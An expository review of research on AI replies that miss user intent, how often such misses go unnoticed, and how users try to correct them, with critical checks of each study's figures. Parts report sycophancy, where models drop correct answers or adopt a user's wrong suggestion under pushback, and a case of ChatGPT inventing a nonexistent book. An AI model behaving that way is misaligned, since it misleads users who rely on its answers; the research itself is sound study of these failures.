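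One repetition is weak evidence, as models can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model takes no account of the deadline and recommends the counter in half of its replies. The answers to the two versions will then differ half the time by chance, and the baker could wrongly conclude that the deadline mattered. If the baker asks each version three times, the chance that all three answers to one version recommend the counter and all three to the other do not is only about 3 percent:

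2 × (1/2)³ × (1/2)³ = 1/32

The reverse check is to change a detail that should *not* matter, such as the distance in the car wash question. If the recommendation changes, the model is probably relying on that detail.

Both checks have limits. The user has to know which detail is decisive, and someone who has overlooked the deadline will not think to change it. An answer can also respond to the deadline and still miss the user's intent, as when the model suggests melting the butter. If the answer does not change, the user still does not know the cause.

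Users can check more quickly by asking the model to list their goal, their limits and any assumptions before it answers. A missing deadline is easier to spot in a four-line list than in a page of advice, and the list may show that the model assumed the user has a pressure cooker. A correct list doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since some of the wrong replies in Jo's car wash experiment stated the requirement but didn't meet it.

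Asking "Are you sure?" takes even less effort but is less informative. Participants in the dissatisfaction study asked this kind of question ten times and rated its effectiveness at 3.8 on average. The researchers also list sycophancy as a problem, where a model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. The model may therefore change its answer only because the user doubted it. A question about the specific problem can work much better, as when Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked. But users can only ask such a question if they have already found the problem.

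Users can also check a request before they send it. Kim and colleagues propose an interface that would highlight the vague parts of a message and suggest ways to complete them. For a request to explain recent issues with autonomous vehicles in simple terms, it would prompt the user to specify which vehicles and issues they meant, how recent the issues should be, and how simple the explanation should be. Kim and colleagues did not build or test the interface, but users can check for these details themselves.

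The evidence for these checks comes mostly from experiments on models, which show that changing a detail can expose an answer that does not depend on it. They do not show whether ordinary users would choose a useful detail or interpret the result correctly. The effectiveness ratings come from users who already knew that the reply was unsatisfactory, so they were judging whether a follow-up fixed a miss, not whether it helped them find one. To test detection, researchers would have to give people a mixture of good and bad replies, ask half of the people to use a check, and compare how many misses each group caught. They would also have to count the good replies that each group rejected, because a check that led users to reject every reply would catch every miss.

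## How many misses go unnoticed?

Users who object to a reply leave evidence in the conversation log, but those who accept a bad reply or quietly give up on it do not. In March 2026, Christopher Potts and Moritz Sudhof tried to count both kinds of failure in *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, and it classified 62,557 of them as failures. Failures included false statements as well as missed intents.

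| Type of failure | Conversations | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible: the user did not react to any problem | 49,368 | 79 |
| Visible: the user reacted, for instance by correcting the model | 7,632 | 12 |
| Mixed: the user reacted to some problems but not others | 5,557 | 9 |

Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitoring system that waits for complaints would catch just 12 percent of failures. But the mixed conversations contain complaints too, and including them raises the share:

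(7,632 + 5,557) / 62,557 ≈ 0.21

A monitor that recognised every complaint would therefore flag only about 21 percent of the failed conversations, and in the mixed ones the complaint would reveal only some of the problems.

### The silent mismatch and seven other categories

Potts and Sudhof sorted the failures into eight categories, and a conversation can belong to several. The first three in the table are the most common, and each outnumbers the visible failures.

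| Category | What happens |
|---|---|
| Walkaway | The user stops writing with the need unmet and no complaint |
| Silent mismatch | The reply serves a different goal, and neither side flags it |
| Confidence trap | The model states something false with certainty, and the user accepts it |
| Drift | The conversation loses touch with the user's original goal |
| Death spiral | The model keeps giving much the same reply despite corrections |
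| Contradiction unravel | The model reverses an earlier claim without acknowledging it |
| Partial recovery | Someone corrects a problem, but the user's goal is only partly met |
| Mystery failure | The user's goal is not met, and no other category explains why |

A *silent mismatch* is the closest of these to a missed intent. The model pursues a goal the user did not have, but the reply is plausible enough that neither the user nor the model points out the difference. The annotator looks for a competent reply that misses the user's goal, a need that nobody addresses, or a subtle misreading of the request. The advice to leave butter on the counter for an hour would be a silent mismatch if the baker with twenty minutes to spare closed the chat without replying, but a visible failure if the baker wrote back "I don't have an hour."

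The annotator used the mystery category for only 10 conversations, which Potts and Sudhof take as a sign that their scheme has few blind spots. But they had told the annotator to use that category sparingly and to prefer any other that fitted even partially. The walkaway category fits almost any failed conversation that simply stops, so the annotator would rarely have needed the mystery category.

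### Creative writing and software

Silent mismatches are closely associated with creative writing and, to a lesser extent, with interface design. Visible failures have their strongest association with software development. To find these links, Potts and Sudhof compared how often a category and a subject occur together with how often they would coincide if they were unrelated. In its usual form, this measure, positive pointwise mutual information, is

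PPMI(c, d) = max(0, log [P(c, d) / (P(c) · P(d))])

where c is a category, d is a subject, and P is the share of cases in which they occur. A score of 0 means that the pair is no more common than chance would make it. The measure can exaggerate rare combinations, and the contrasts between subjects are weaker in the plain percentages.

Potts and Sudhof suggest that programmers complain more because they can check the output and often have the expertise to spot mistakes. Users can also find out that code is wrong without reading it if it fails to run, but a short story with the wrong mood produces no such error.

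For creative writing requests, annotators also have the least evidence of what the user wanted, because someone who asks for a poem may not have decided what it should be like.

### Two models reading the same summary

Potts and Sudhof labeled each conversation in two stages. In the first, three models (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) tagged each turn for 63 "signals", such as a factual error by the assistant or frustration from the user. In the second, the annotator assigned the final labels without seeing the conversation, using only a short summary of the tags that noted where the models had agreed.

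They compared this method with two others by having Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 label 10,000 conversations. The table gives Cohen's kappa for the two models.

| What the annotators read | Type of failure | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of signals | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Transcript | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The annotators agreed most when they worked from the summaries, but this does not show that their labels are right. Both annotators read the same summary, so a mistake in it would probably lead them both to the same wrong label.

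For example, the models agreed almost perfectly on the confidence trap category when they worked from summaries, with a kappa of 0.92. But to identify a confidence trap, an annotator has to know that a statement was false and that the model stated it too confidently. When the models tagged the conversations themselves, kappa was 0.49 for factual errors, 0.46 for false confidence, and 0.55 for whether a reply missed the user's intent.

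Potts and Sudhof also write that the annotators disagreed on only 6 percent of cases, but each "case" is a yes-or-no decision about one of four labels (invisible, mixed, visible or no failure). If one model calls a conversation invisible and the other calls it a success, they disagree on two of the four decisions. Their disagreement on the four labels was 9, 4, 4 and 7 percent, so the share of conversations that received different labels was about

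(9 + 4 + 4 + 7) / 2 = 12 percent

The same calculation gives about 28 percent when the models read transcripts. In that condition, kappa was 0.42 for whether a conversation was free of failure and only 0.16 for the walkaway, the most common category.

Potts and Sudhof each read 100 conversations to develop the categories, but they report no comparison between the final labels and human labels. They argue that careful human review is often feasible only with help from AI, and that Opus 4.6 can reliably detect failures by the much weaker models in WildChat. The second argument is reasonable for a broken program or a wrong date, but less convincing for intent, because a stronger model still has no access to a deadline that the user never typed.

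### The same requests on newer models

WildChat's models are now old, so Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 conversations with a single user message and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 answer the same requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7 percent for the original replies to under 10 percent for the newer models' replies, and most of the remaining failures were invisible.

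The drop suggests real progress, but the invisibility of the failures means little. Each test paired an old request with a new reply that no user saw, so nobody could object to the reply and almost any failure had to be invisible.

There are also reasons to doubt the size of the drop. Opus 4.6 was both the annotator and one of the models tested, so it may overlook mistakes it would make itself, and the argument that a much stronger model can catch a weaker one's failures no longer applies. The starting figure of 41.7 percent is also hard to reconcile with the total of 62,557 failed conversations out of 100,000. About 63 percent of the 100,000 had one user message. If 41.7 percent of those had failed, about 98 percent of the longer conversations would have had to fail to reach that total, which seems implausible. The 2,000 requests were probably easier than usual, or the annotator judged them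 differently.

The signals show what changed between the original replies and those from Sonnet 4.6. The last column shows how much the annotators agreed on each signal.

| Signal | Original replies (%) | Sonnet 4.6 (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without clarifying the request | 39.5 | 21.7 | 0.21 |
| Silent assumption | 15.8 | 10.0 | 0.20 |
| Over-delivery | 17.2 | 27.9 | 0.10 |
| Stalled conversation | 8.3 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
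| Malfunction | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.78 |

Sonnet 4.6 apparently made fewer silent assumptions but more often gave users more than they asked for. Neither trend is reliable, because the annotators barely agreed on what counts as a silent assumption or over-delivery. Over-delivery was far more common than failure, so the annotator must have judged most replies that over-delivered to be successful.

Potts and Sudhof suggest that malfunctions rose because users now expect more from AI. Higher expectations cannot explain the increase in this test, because it reused requests that users wrote in 2023 and 2024.

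### What silence can mean

Satisfied users also leave without comment, so only the annotator's opinion of the reply separates a success from an invisible failure in the log. Nobody asked the users for their opinion. The 63 percent of conversations with only one user message could not include a complaint about the reply. Among conversations with more than one user message, 50 percent of failures were invisible, compared with 79 percent overall.

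The broader claim, that most failures in the log draw no complaint, holds for the full sample even if many of the labels are wrong. Suppose that the visible and mixed labels are all correct but some of the failures labeled invisible were really successes. For invisible failures to make up only half of the total, their number would have to fall from 49,368 to 13,189, so the annotator would have to have mislabeled 73 percent of them.

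Users who don't complain about a failure may still have noticed it. The definition of an invisible failure includes problems that users caught but did not react to, as well as those they missed. In Kim and colleagues' study of dissatisfied ChatGPT users, participants had noticed all the problems they reported but did nothing further about roughly a third of them.

Potts and Sudhof both work at Bigspin AI, and Potts is also at Stanford University. According to TWiT's *Can Your AI Be Failing Silently?*, Bigspin analyses conversations between users and AI systems to find this type of failure. It therefore stands to gain if companies believe their existing monitoring misses most problems. Potts and Sudhof have released their data and code, so other researchers can check the labels. They also counted borderline conversations as visible failures, which lowered their headline figure.

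### When researchers plant the miss

Researchers can't tell from a log what someone noticed, but they can come closer with an experiment that plants a known fault in a reply. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to do everyday planning, such as arranging a trip to New York or choosing a smart lock to buy. Each person received three replies of about 200 words. One met all the stated requirements, and each of the other two broke one of them. For example, a reply might recommend a lock that takes two weeks to arrive when the user needed it installed within one. The requirements stayed on the screen beside the reply.

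For half the participants, the assistant first asked two clarifying questions about their preferences. Its replies followed the answers, but two of the three still broke a requirement.

| | No questions (%) | Questions first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61 | 76 |
| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged | 39 | 52 |
| Named the fault when asking for changes | 38 | 30 |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed the fault | 50 | 40 |

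The differences in acceptance were statistically significant, but those in naming and noticing the fault were not. Even without the questions, participants recalled noticing only half the faults, although they needed no outside knowledge to find them.

Participants sometimes kept faults they had noticed. They left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24 percent of the time when they later reported having noticed the specific problem, 90 percent when they reported only suspecting that something was wrong, and 92 percent when they reported noticing nothing. Based on these rates, participants kept about 220 faulty paragraphs in total. They said they had noticed the fault in about 39 of these and suspected something in another 76, which together make up slightly more than half.

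Participants gave these accounts after the researchers had explained each fault, so hindsight may have led some to overstate what they had noticed. They also had nothing at stake, since none of them had to use the lock or take the trip. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that users who don't mention a fault have failed to notice it.

Missed requirements may be easier to spot than false statements. In a pilot by Zheng and colleagues, six of 21 people identified a broken requirement, but only one identified a factual error. The researchers left factual errors out of the main experiment because so few people would have found them.

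### Feeling understood

The clarifying questions made participants less careful. They spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a reply, compared with 81 for those who received no questions, and reported less need to double-check it. They felt the assistant understood them better, though they did not trust it significantly more.

The effect was concentrated in the topics the assistant had asked about. Participants accepted 60 percent of replies with a fault in one of those topics, but only 43 percent of those with a fault elsewhere. Someone who had said they would install the lock themselves, and then read about a lock suited to that, might easily miss the delivery date.

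Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations that their data cannot distinguish. Answering a question and seeing the answer reflected in the reply may make the topic feel settled, as grounding does between people. Or users may look less closely at a paragraph because it contains the option they chose. Under either explanation, a reply that shows the model processed one part of the request can lead the user to assume it processed the rest.

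### Advice from a model that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether users grow more careful after repeated bad answers. Participants answered difficult questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, discussed five of them with a model, and could then change their answers. Depending on the group, the model argued for the correct answer always, half of the time or never.

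When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on a consistently helpful model 67 percent of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21 percent. Without this feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the helpful one 38 percent. They had little chance of detecting the errors on their own, because the researchers had selected questions that people tend to get wrong.

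Intent differs here because the baker knows about the twenty minutes and will soon find out whether the butter is soft. But a user who asks for a summary of a report they have not read may never learn what the summary left out.

Whether users notice a miss also depends on their effort and motivation. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people could consult an AI assistant on reasoning problems. The researchers secretly controlled whether its answers were right. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant also raised people's confidence, even when it had led them to an error.

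According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, participants rejected faulty advice 42 percent of the time, up from 20 percent, when they received immediate feedback and a small payment for correct answers. They received both together, so the result does not show which one helped. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), paying people for accuracy led them to seek AI advice less and answer more accurately. People therefore accept some bad replies because they lack a reason to check, as well as because they lack the ability.

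### Length, confident wording and fluency

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues studied how the wording of a reply affects how much people believe it. Across the two main experiments, 301 people read a model's answer and explanation and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. They generally overestimated the accuracy of GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 (an older Google model) and a version of GPT-4o.

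The researchers then varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra text did not make the answer more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, measured from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Confident wording therefore helps readers only if the model uses it selectively.

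The evidence on length is mixed. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 professionals judge 15 replies to critical-thinking questions. Seven of the replies reached a wrong conclusion. Participants had an estimated 25 percent chance of judging a short wrong reply correctly, 54 percent for a medium one and 31 percent for a long one. But the longest reply had only 150 words, and replies of different lengths answered different questions. With only seven wrong replies across three lengths, one unusually easy question could have produced the higher figure for medium replies.

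*Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a larger experiment, found no link between how far an assistant's answers persuaded people and either their length or their readability, the closest measure of fluency in any of these experiments. It could not fully isolate either feature, because the versions that differed in length and readability also differed in warmth and in how closely they fitted the user's context. It is plausible that fluent prose hides errors, and *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that readers can mistake a smooth explanation for their own understanding, but these experiments give the idea little direct support.

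Readers can also miss a wrong answer because they expected it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), participants asked follow-up questions about 29 percent of an assistant's wrong answers and 34 percent of its correct ones. They also spent less time on the questions it got wrong, about 63 seconds compared with 71, and were more confident in their own answers to them. One possible explanation given in the paper is that participants' intuitions about these questions were also wrong. If so, an answer by association may be especially easy to overlook when the reader makes the same association. For instance, people who chose walking in the car wash survey would have had no reason to question a model that also chose it.

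## How do users try to correct a miss, and does it work?

A baker who has only twenty minutes and notices that the reply requires an hour on the counter can respond in several ways. The names of the first three in the table come from Shaikh and colleagues, who looked for such responses in chat logs.

| Move | What the baker does |
|---|---|
| Repair | Writes "I need it soft in twenty minutes, not two hours" |
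| Reformulation | Writes "How can I soften cold butter within twenty minutes?" |
| Restart | Opens a new chat and asks again |
| Acceptance | Puts the butter on the counter and bakes late |
| Leaving | Closes the chat and looks elsewhere |

A repair tells the model what was wrong with its reply, while a reformulation only restates the request. A restart, in which the user opens a new chat, removes the failed reply from the model's input, along with anything useful in the first chat. It also lets the user put every requirement into one message, which may help because models tend to do worse when a request arrives in pieces. When a user doesn't try to correct the reply, a log doesn't show whether they accepted it or gave up.

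### "No i meant"

In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates from their 2025 study. They use "repair literacy" to mean the skills that students develop by diagnosing and recovering from AI failures.

Many of the students' corrections are very short. One wrote "no i mean without using boolean", and another "i meant Hammett: 'Crooked Souls'". A third student told ChatGPT to keep "the whole essay" and only cut about 300 words. One message reads, "no i mean about me. I am in college studying computer science." The paper prints these messages without the replies that prompted them, so a reader can't tell whether ChatGPT had overlooked a stated detail or the student was giving it for the first time.

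Other students rejected a reply without explaining why ("that's wrong tho") or insisted on an answer, as in "i said its A, so say that". Ammari and colleagues suggest that students who insist believe the model is withholding the right answer and will give it if pressed. But if ChatGPT then answers A, the student learns only that it will say A when told to. A student working through a chemical engineering problem gave a much more useful correction, telling ChatGPT "you forgot to include the density" and supplying the right equation, but they could do this only because they already knew the subject.

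Students also left without objecting. When one asked for recent young-adult fiction, ChatGPT recommended a nonexistent book and gave it a plot and a publication date. The student asked where to find it, and ChatGPT suggested bookshops and libraries. The student then asked one unrelated question and stopped writing. Ammari and colleagues interpret such exits as a quiet sign of distrust. That may be right, but this student could equally have gone to a library to look for the book.

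### How often users and models clarify

To measure these moves on a larger scale, Shaikh and colleagues compared three sets of English conversations. WildChat and logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on OpenAI models, contain real chats with AI assistants. In the third set, MultiWOZ, people played both the user and the assistant, mostly to find and book things such as hotels and trains.

The paper lists 55,344 conversations from WildChat, 13,100 from Bing Chat and 490 from MultiWOZ, with exactly two messages per conversation in all three datasets. This can't be a full count, because a request, a reply and a correction already make three messages.

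GPT-4o-mini labelled each turn, and its labels agreed reasonably well with human ones overall. The evidence for individual labels is thin, though, because the hand-labelled test set contained only ten repairs, eleven reformulations and seven clarifications. Clarifications had an F1 score of 0.67, compared with 0.74 for repairs and 0.78 for reformulations. Human annotators had trouble with clarifications too. Many of their early disagreements were about whether a question was a clarification, which asks what the other party meant, or a *follow-up*, which builds on a reply the person has understood ("Can you make it longer?").

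In the two sets of AI chats, users clarified in 6 percent of their turns and models in 2 percent. According to the abstract, models were "three times less likely to initiate clarification" than humans, but the humans in this comparison are the users, who have a different role in the conversation. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also clarified in 2 percent of their turns, so the data does not show that a human assistant would have asked for clarification more often than a model.

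Human and AI assistants differed much more in other ways. Models over-responded in 45 percent of their turns, compared with 5 percent for people playing the assistant. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-ups as AI assistants did, but only 1.7 times as many as human assistants. Part of this gap probably comes from the tasks, since an assistant has to ask for a date to book a train but can write a poem without asking anything. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that the different tasks make direct comparison difficult.

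Training may also discourage models from asking questions. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, 2024) found that training on current preference data made models produce fewer grounding acts. This may be because people who compare two single replies tend to prefer the one that already contains an answer.

### Repairs, reformulations and restarts

According to the 2025 paper, 18 percent of user turns in the AI chats were repairs and 5 percent were reformulations. It also reports that 10.7 percent of WildChat sessions were restarts and describes this as higher than the rate of repair, although it is lower than the 18 percent given for repairs.

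The restart figure covers only WildChat, while the repair figure is an average across WildChat and Bing Chat. If the repair rate in WildChat were below 10.7 percent, the rate in Bing Chat would have to be above 25 percent for a simple average of 18 percent. That seems unlikely, because elsewhere in the paper Bing Chat users correct the assistant less often than WildChat users. A simpler explanation is that the two figures are swapped in the text, and 5 percent of turns were repairs and 18 percent were reformulations. The combined rate is 23 percent either way, compared with 7 percent when the assistant was human.

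Shaikh and colleagues counted a session as a restart if it opened by repairing or reformulating an instruction the same user gave in the previous 30 minutes. They looked only at users with more than one session, so the 10.7 percent figure does not apply to all WildChat conversations. The rule may also count sessions from some satisfied users, such as someone who liked a poem and came back for another version.

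### Does one miss lead to another?

Corrections tend to come in runs. In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn addressed a failure was

P(correction) = 0.12

but it was much higher if the previous turn had done so:

P(correction | previous turn was a correction) = 0.30

In Bing Chat, the chance rose from 0.08 to 0.32. Shaikh and colleagues say the chance tripled, although it rose 2.5-fold in WildChat and fourfold in Bing Chat. The starting values are also well below the combined rate of 23 percent. These values are for the first turn, so the gap is possibly due to more corrections in later turns, or to the two calculations using different totals.

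About 30 percent of corrections were followed by another correction, so the model had apparently failed again. The other 70 percent could include users who gave up as well as users who got what they wanted, so these figures give only a rough idea of whether corrections work.

Shaikh and colleagues write of failures "compounding", which suggests that the first miss helps to cause the next. The same numbers could arise without any such effect. Suppose that 80 percent of conversations involve easy requests, where each turn has a 5 percent chance of being a correction, and 20 percent involve hard ones, where the chance is 40 percent. Earlier turns make no difference in either group. The overall chance of a correction is then

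0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.12

and the chance of a correction straight after another one is

(0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.40²) / 0.12 ≈ 0.28

This is very close to the observed 0.30. The chance goes up because a conversation that has already needed one correction is probably a hard one. Users also differ in how readily they complain, which would produce the same pattern. Turns in which users build on a reply also cluster, and in WildChat the chance of such a turn rises from 0.32 to 0.47. Lasting differences between conversations would explain both patterns.

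A first miss might make a second more likely, for example because the failed reply stays in the model's input and the model continues along the same lines. Researchers could test this by inserting a miss into a random subset of similar conversations and comparing how often later replies miss in the two groups.

### RIFTS and the value of asking first

If a model asked the right question at the start, the user might not need to correct it later. Shaikh and colleagues built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening messages from WildChat, to test whether models ask a question when one is needed and otherwise just answer.

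To choose the messages, they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict the user's next move from the opening message alone. It did only slightly better than guessing, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.61 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers kept the messages it had predicted correctly and with the most confidence.

| Predicted next move by the user | Example | Reply that scores a point |
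|---|---|---|
| Builds on the reply | A request for a short name for a technical blog | Asks a follow-up question |
| Corrects a failure | "I need to remove a heart" | Asks for clarification |
| Clarifies something | "What causes tailbone pain?" | Asks for clarification |
| None of these | A choice between two slogans for suppliers | Does neither |

All seven models tested scored between about 24 and 27 percent. The paper points out that this is worse than the 33 percent expected from choosing among the three kinds of reply at random. But a model that never asked anything would score about 24 percent, because 139 of the 578 test messages call for no question:

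139 / 578 ≈ 0.24

The models behaved almost exactly like this. On average, they were right 96 percent of the time when no question was needed and about 2 percent of the time when one was needed. The newest model was o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, so these scores do not describe current assistants.

The answer key is also debatable. A list of common causes seems a good first reply to the question about tailbone pain. Another test message asks for a prediction of a football match between Blackburn Rovers and West Bromwich Albion. Shaikh and colleagues include it partly because the models lacked live information. A clarifying question would not supply that information.

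The paper also tested a simple remedy, in which a separately trained forecaster checked each message and, when it predicted trouble, added an instruction to ask for clarification or ask a follow-up question. This raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B from about 24 to 54 percent. The paper claims a lead of at least 32 percent over every other model, but its table shows a lead of 27.5 percentage points over the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

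The result shows that a model will ask questions when told to, and that a forecaster can often pick the messages where asking a question scores well on RIFTS. The test is fairly easy, because the researchers trained this forecaster the same way as the forecaster that selected the test messages. No user read the replies, so the experiment does not show that the questions prevented any misses. The questions could even have a downside, since people in Zheng and colleagues' planning experiment checked replies less carefully after answering clarifying questions.

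### How models respond to being questioned

Researchers can rarely tell from a real conversation whether a correction produced the right answer. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, avoided this difficulty by giving five models arithmetic word problems. Of these, 2,511 had a known solution and 2,600 were unsolvable, including one in which Faye arranges her crayons in rows of minus six.

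After each answer, a scripted user responded in one of three ways:

- "Are you sure?"
- "Are you sure that [the model's answer] is correct?"
- "Shouldn't it be 36?"

The number 36 was never the right answer. A reliable model would keep its correct answers whichever of the three responses it received, and reconsider its wrong ones. The table gives the results for the solvable problems, as ranges where they differed between responses.

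| Model | Kept a correct answer (%) | Corrected a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99 | about 5–10 |
| Phi-4 | 97–100 | about 5–10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 12–24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled version) | 57–69 | 62–70 |
| Mistral 7B | 63–92 | up to 62 |

When questioned, GPT-4o and Phi-4, a Microsoft model, hardly ever changed a correct answer, but they also kept most of their wrong ones. DeepSeek corrected about two thirds of its errors but also changed many answers that had been right. Since 95 percent of its first answers were correct, questioning it did more harm than good overall.

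The size of that harm is uncertain. The table's percentages imply that DeepSeek was right on about 62 percent of the solvable problems after the user's response, but the paper's appendix gives 37 percent. Mistral's figures conflict in a similar way. Claude's correction rate is also imprecise, because Claude made only about 50 mistakes on the solvable problems.

All five models did worse on the unsolvable problems. Their first replies were right only 18 to 45 percent of the time, and the wrong ones usually calculated a number anyway. The researchers had told the models to put their final answer in a box, which may have made some less likely to decline to give one. An estimated 42 percent (Phi-4) to 70 percent (Claude) of the wrong replies did mention a problem with the question, based on a simple classifier with an accuracy of 75 percent.

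When the user asked whether Claude was sure, Claude changed between 34 and 46 percent of its wrong answers to say that the problem had no solution. When the user suggested 36, it made that correction only 13 percent of the time and gave a new wrong answer in 39 percent of cases. Claude answered 36 a total of 1,127 times across the 2,600 unsolvable problems. GPT-4o almost never adopted the suggested number, but it kept about three quarters of its wrong answers. The paper's title fits Claude's behaviour better on the unsolvable problems than on the solvable ones, where Claude kept 98 percent of its correct answers.

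Lachenmaier and colleagues expect similar patterns outside mathematics, but corrections of intent differ because the user is usually the best authority on what they meant. A user can easily be wrong about a sum, so a model should not accept 36 just because the user suggests it, but it should accept "I meant JavaScript, not Python" without debate. A model that holds to correct arithmetic under pressure could still be very good at accepting corrections of intent, which this experiment did not test.

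The scripted responses also contain much less information than a good repair. The dissatisfied ChatGPT users in Kim and colleagues' study rated more specific requests as more effective than questions like "Are you sure?", although most of their dissatisfactions remained unresolved. Even a clear correction may not be enough, as Lachenmaier and colleagues cite 2023 research in which GPT models often failed to use a correction properly in their next reply.

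### Rewriting the request automatically

Software could also rewrite a request before the model answers it, which would save the user from having to rephrase it. *User Intent Recognition and Satisfaction with Large Language Models* (Bodonhelyi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, both now long out of date.

Each participant read the start of ten conversations from a public dataset and wrote a message to continue each one. The model assigned each message to one of 24 categories, such as "decision support" or "tutorial requests", and the participant accepted the category or chose a better one. They then compared two answers, one to their original message and one to a rewritten version, without knowing which was which. After exclusions, the study included 116 people who used GPT-3.5 and 95 who used GPT-4.

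The model rewrote messages by correcting their English, summarising the conversation so far and adding a template for each message's category. The template for a tutorial request begins "Provide a step-by-step tutorial or instruction on how to effectively".

GPT-3.5 chose the right category 75 percent of the time and GPT-4 did so 90 percent of the time. The researchers compared preferences only in cases where the model had chosen correctly and the two answers were of similar length. Even so, participants preferred the answer to their original message 56.6 percent of the time with GPT-3.5 (p = 0.007) and 53.5 percent with GPT-4 (p = 0.098). Only the GPT-3.5 result was statistically significant, so the GPT-4 result is compatible with no preference either way.

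This surprised Bodonhelyi and colleagues, who expected from earlier research that rewriting would help. But their categories describe the type of request and leave out most of what the user wants. A model could correctly classify the butter question as a tutorial request and still give step-by-step instructions for leaving the butter on the counter. The templates may also have made some answers worse by adding requests the user hadn't made, such as for a "comprehensive" response or "in-depth" guidance. Because the rewriting changed the language, the context and the instructions together, the study can't show which change mattered. The participants were also continuing someone else's conversation, so many probably had no real need for either answer.

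Participants still said they would probably use the templates, with average ratings of 4.0 in the GPT-3.5 group and 3.8 in the GPT-4 group on a five-point scale. They did not know that they had tended to prefer the answers written without the templates, and one of the questions described the templates as a way to make conversations "more effective".

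## How do users explain a miss, and are they right?

Users can often fix a miss without knowing what caused it, but to prevent the next one they have to act on some explanation. A user who blames their own wording will rewrite the request, while one who thinks the model lacks facts will paste them in. Either remedy may do nothing if the explanation is wrong.

### What students say

In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students at one university why language models hallucinate. Fifty-two offered an explanation, although nine of them said they were unsure. The table shows five of the explanations and the remedy each suggests.

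| Explanation | A student's words | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt was unclear | The "prompt is not well-structured and clear" | Rewrite the request |
| The model copied the nearest text | Models "check their dataset for the closest piece of data that they learned" | Ask for the source |
| It lacks the data | "I just assume that it is not in its training data" | Supply the facts |
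| It forgot | Long conversations affect its "memory retention" | Repeat the details |
| It has a bug | "these codes may have some errors" | Wait for a fix |

Most of the students also mentioned how models generate text. More than 40 percent of the comments on that theme referred to predicting likely words, which is close to the standard account. But the students answered online and could look things up, and one wrote that they had done "some research" first. People without technical training might give very different answers.

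The students used "hallucination" for much more than missed intent. About a quarter of their 87 comments on specific problems were about wrong or nonexistent sources, and others described invented facts. But some described misses, such as "I ask something and it gives another thing," or an answer that relied on assumptions the student had never made. Explanations that fit invented citations may not fit replies that miss the user's intent, such as one that ignores a deadline.

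The survey also asked about causes in general, not about a particular reply. A student who says that models predict likely words is right, but the same process produces the good replies, so this answer doesn't explain why a particular reply missed.

### When researchers know the cause

In an older experiment, researchers could check users' explanations against a known cause. Goetsu and Sakai (2020), in *Different Types of Voice User Interface Failures*, had 30 people operate a calendar by voice. The system used fixed rules to match each request to a command, such as creating or deleting an event. Developers call these commands "intents", a narrower sense of the word than "what the user wants to achieve".

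In one task, participants had to rename a calendar event to "Christmas". Amazon's Alexa software converted that word to December 25, so the calendar assigned the request to the wrong command. Across all the tasks, participants noticed 189 errors of this kind and could not tell why 130 of them (68.8 percent) had happened. They did better when the system had no rule for their phrasing, correctly blaming the wording in 72 of 150 cases.

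People who suspect a speech recognition error can repeat themselves more slowly, and those who suspect their phrasing can rephrase. People with no explanation have little basis for choosing what to try next. Participants rated their frustration at 4.4 out of 5 for the Christmas task, compared with 2.7 for a task not designed to cause failures.

Goetsu and Sakai caused these errors on purpose, so the numbers don't show how common they were in ordinary use. Most participants had a computer science background, and other people might have found the errors even harder to explain. The calendar is also only loosely comparable to a chatbot. Its developers could look up which command the system had chosen, but a language model doesn't assign requests to a fixed list of commands, so there is no equivalent record to check.

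### What programmers assume

Users' requests can also reveal their theories. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, examined 11,429 WildChat conversations involving Python. Language models flagged possible misconceptions, then people checked 754 of the conversations and found at least one potential misconception in 450 of them.

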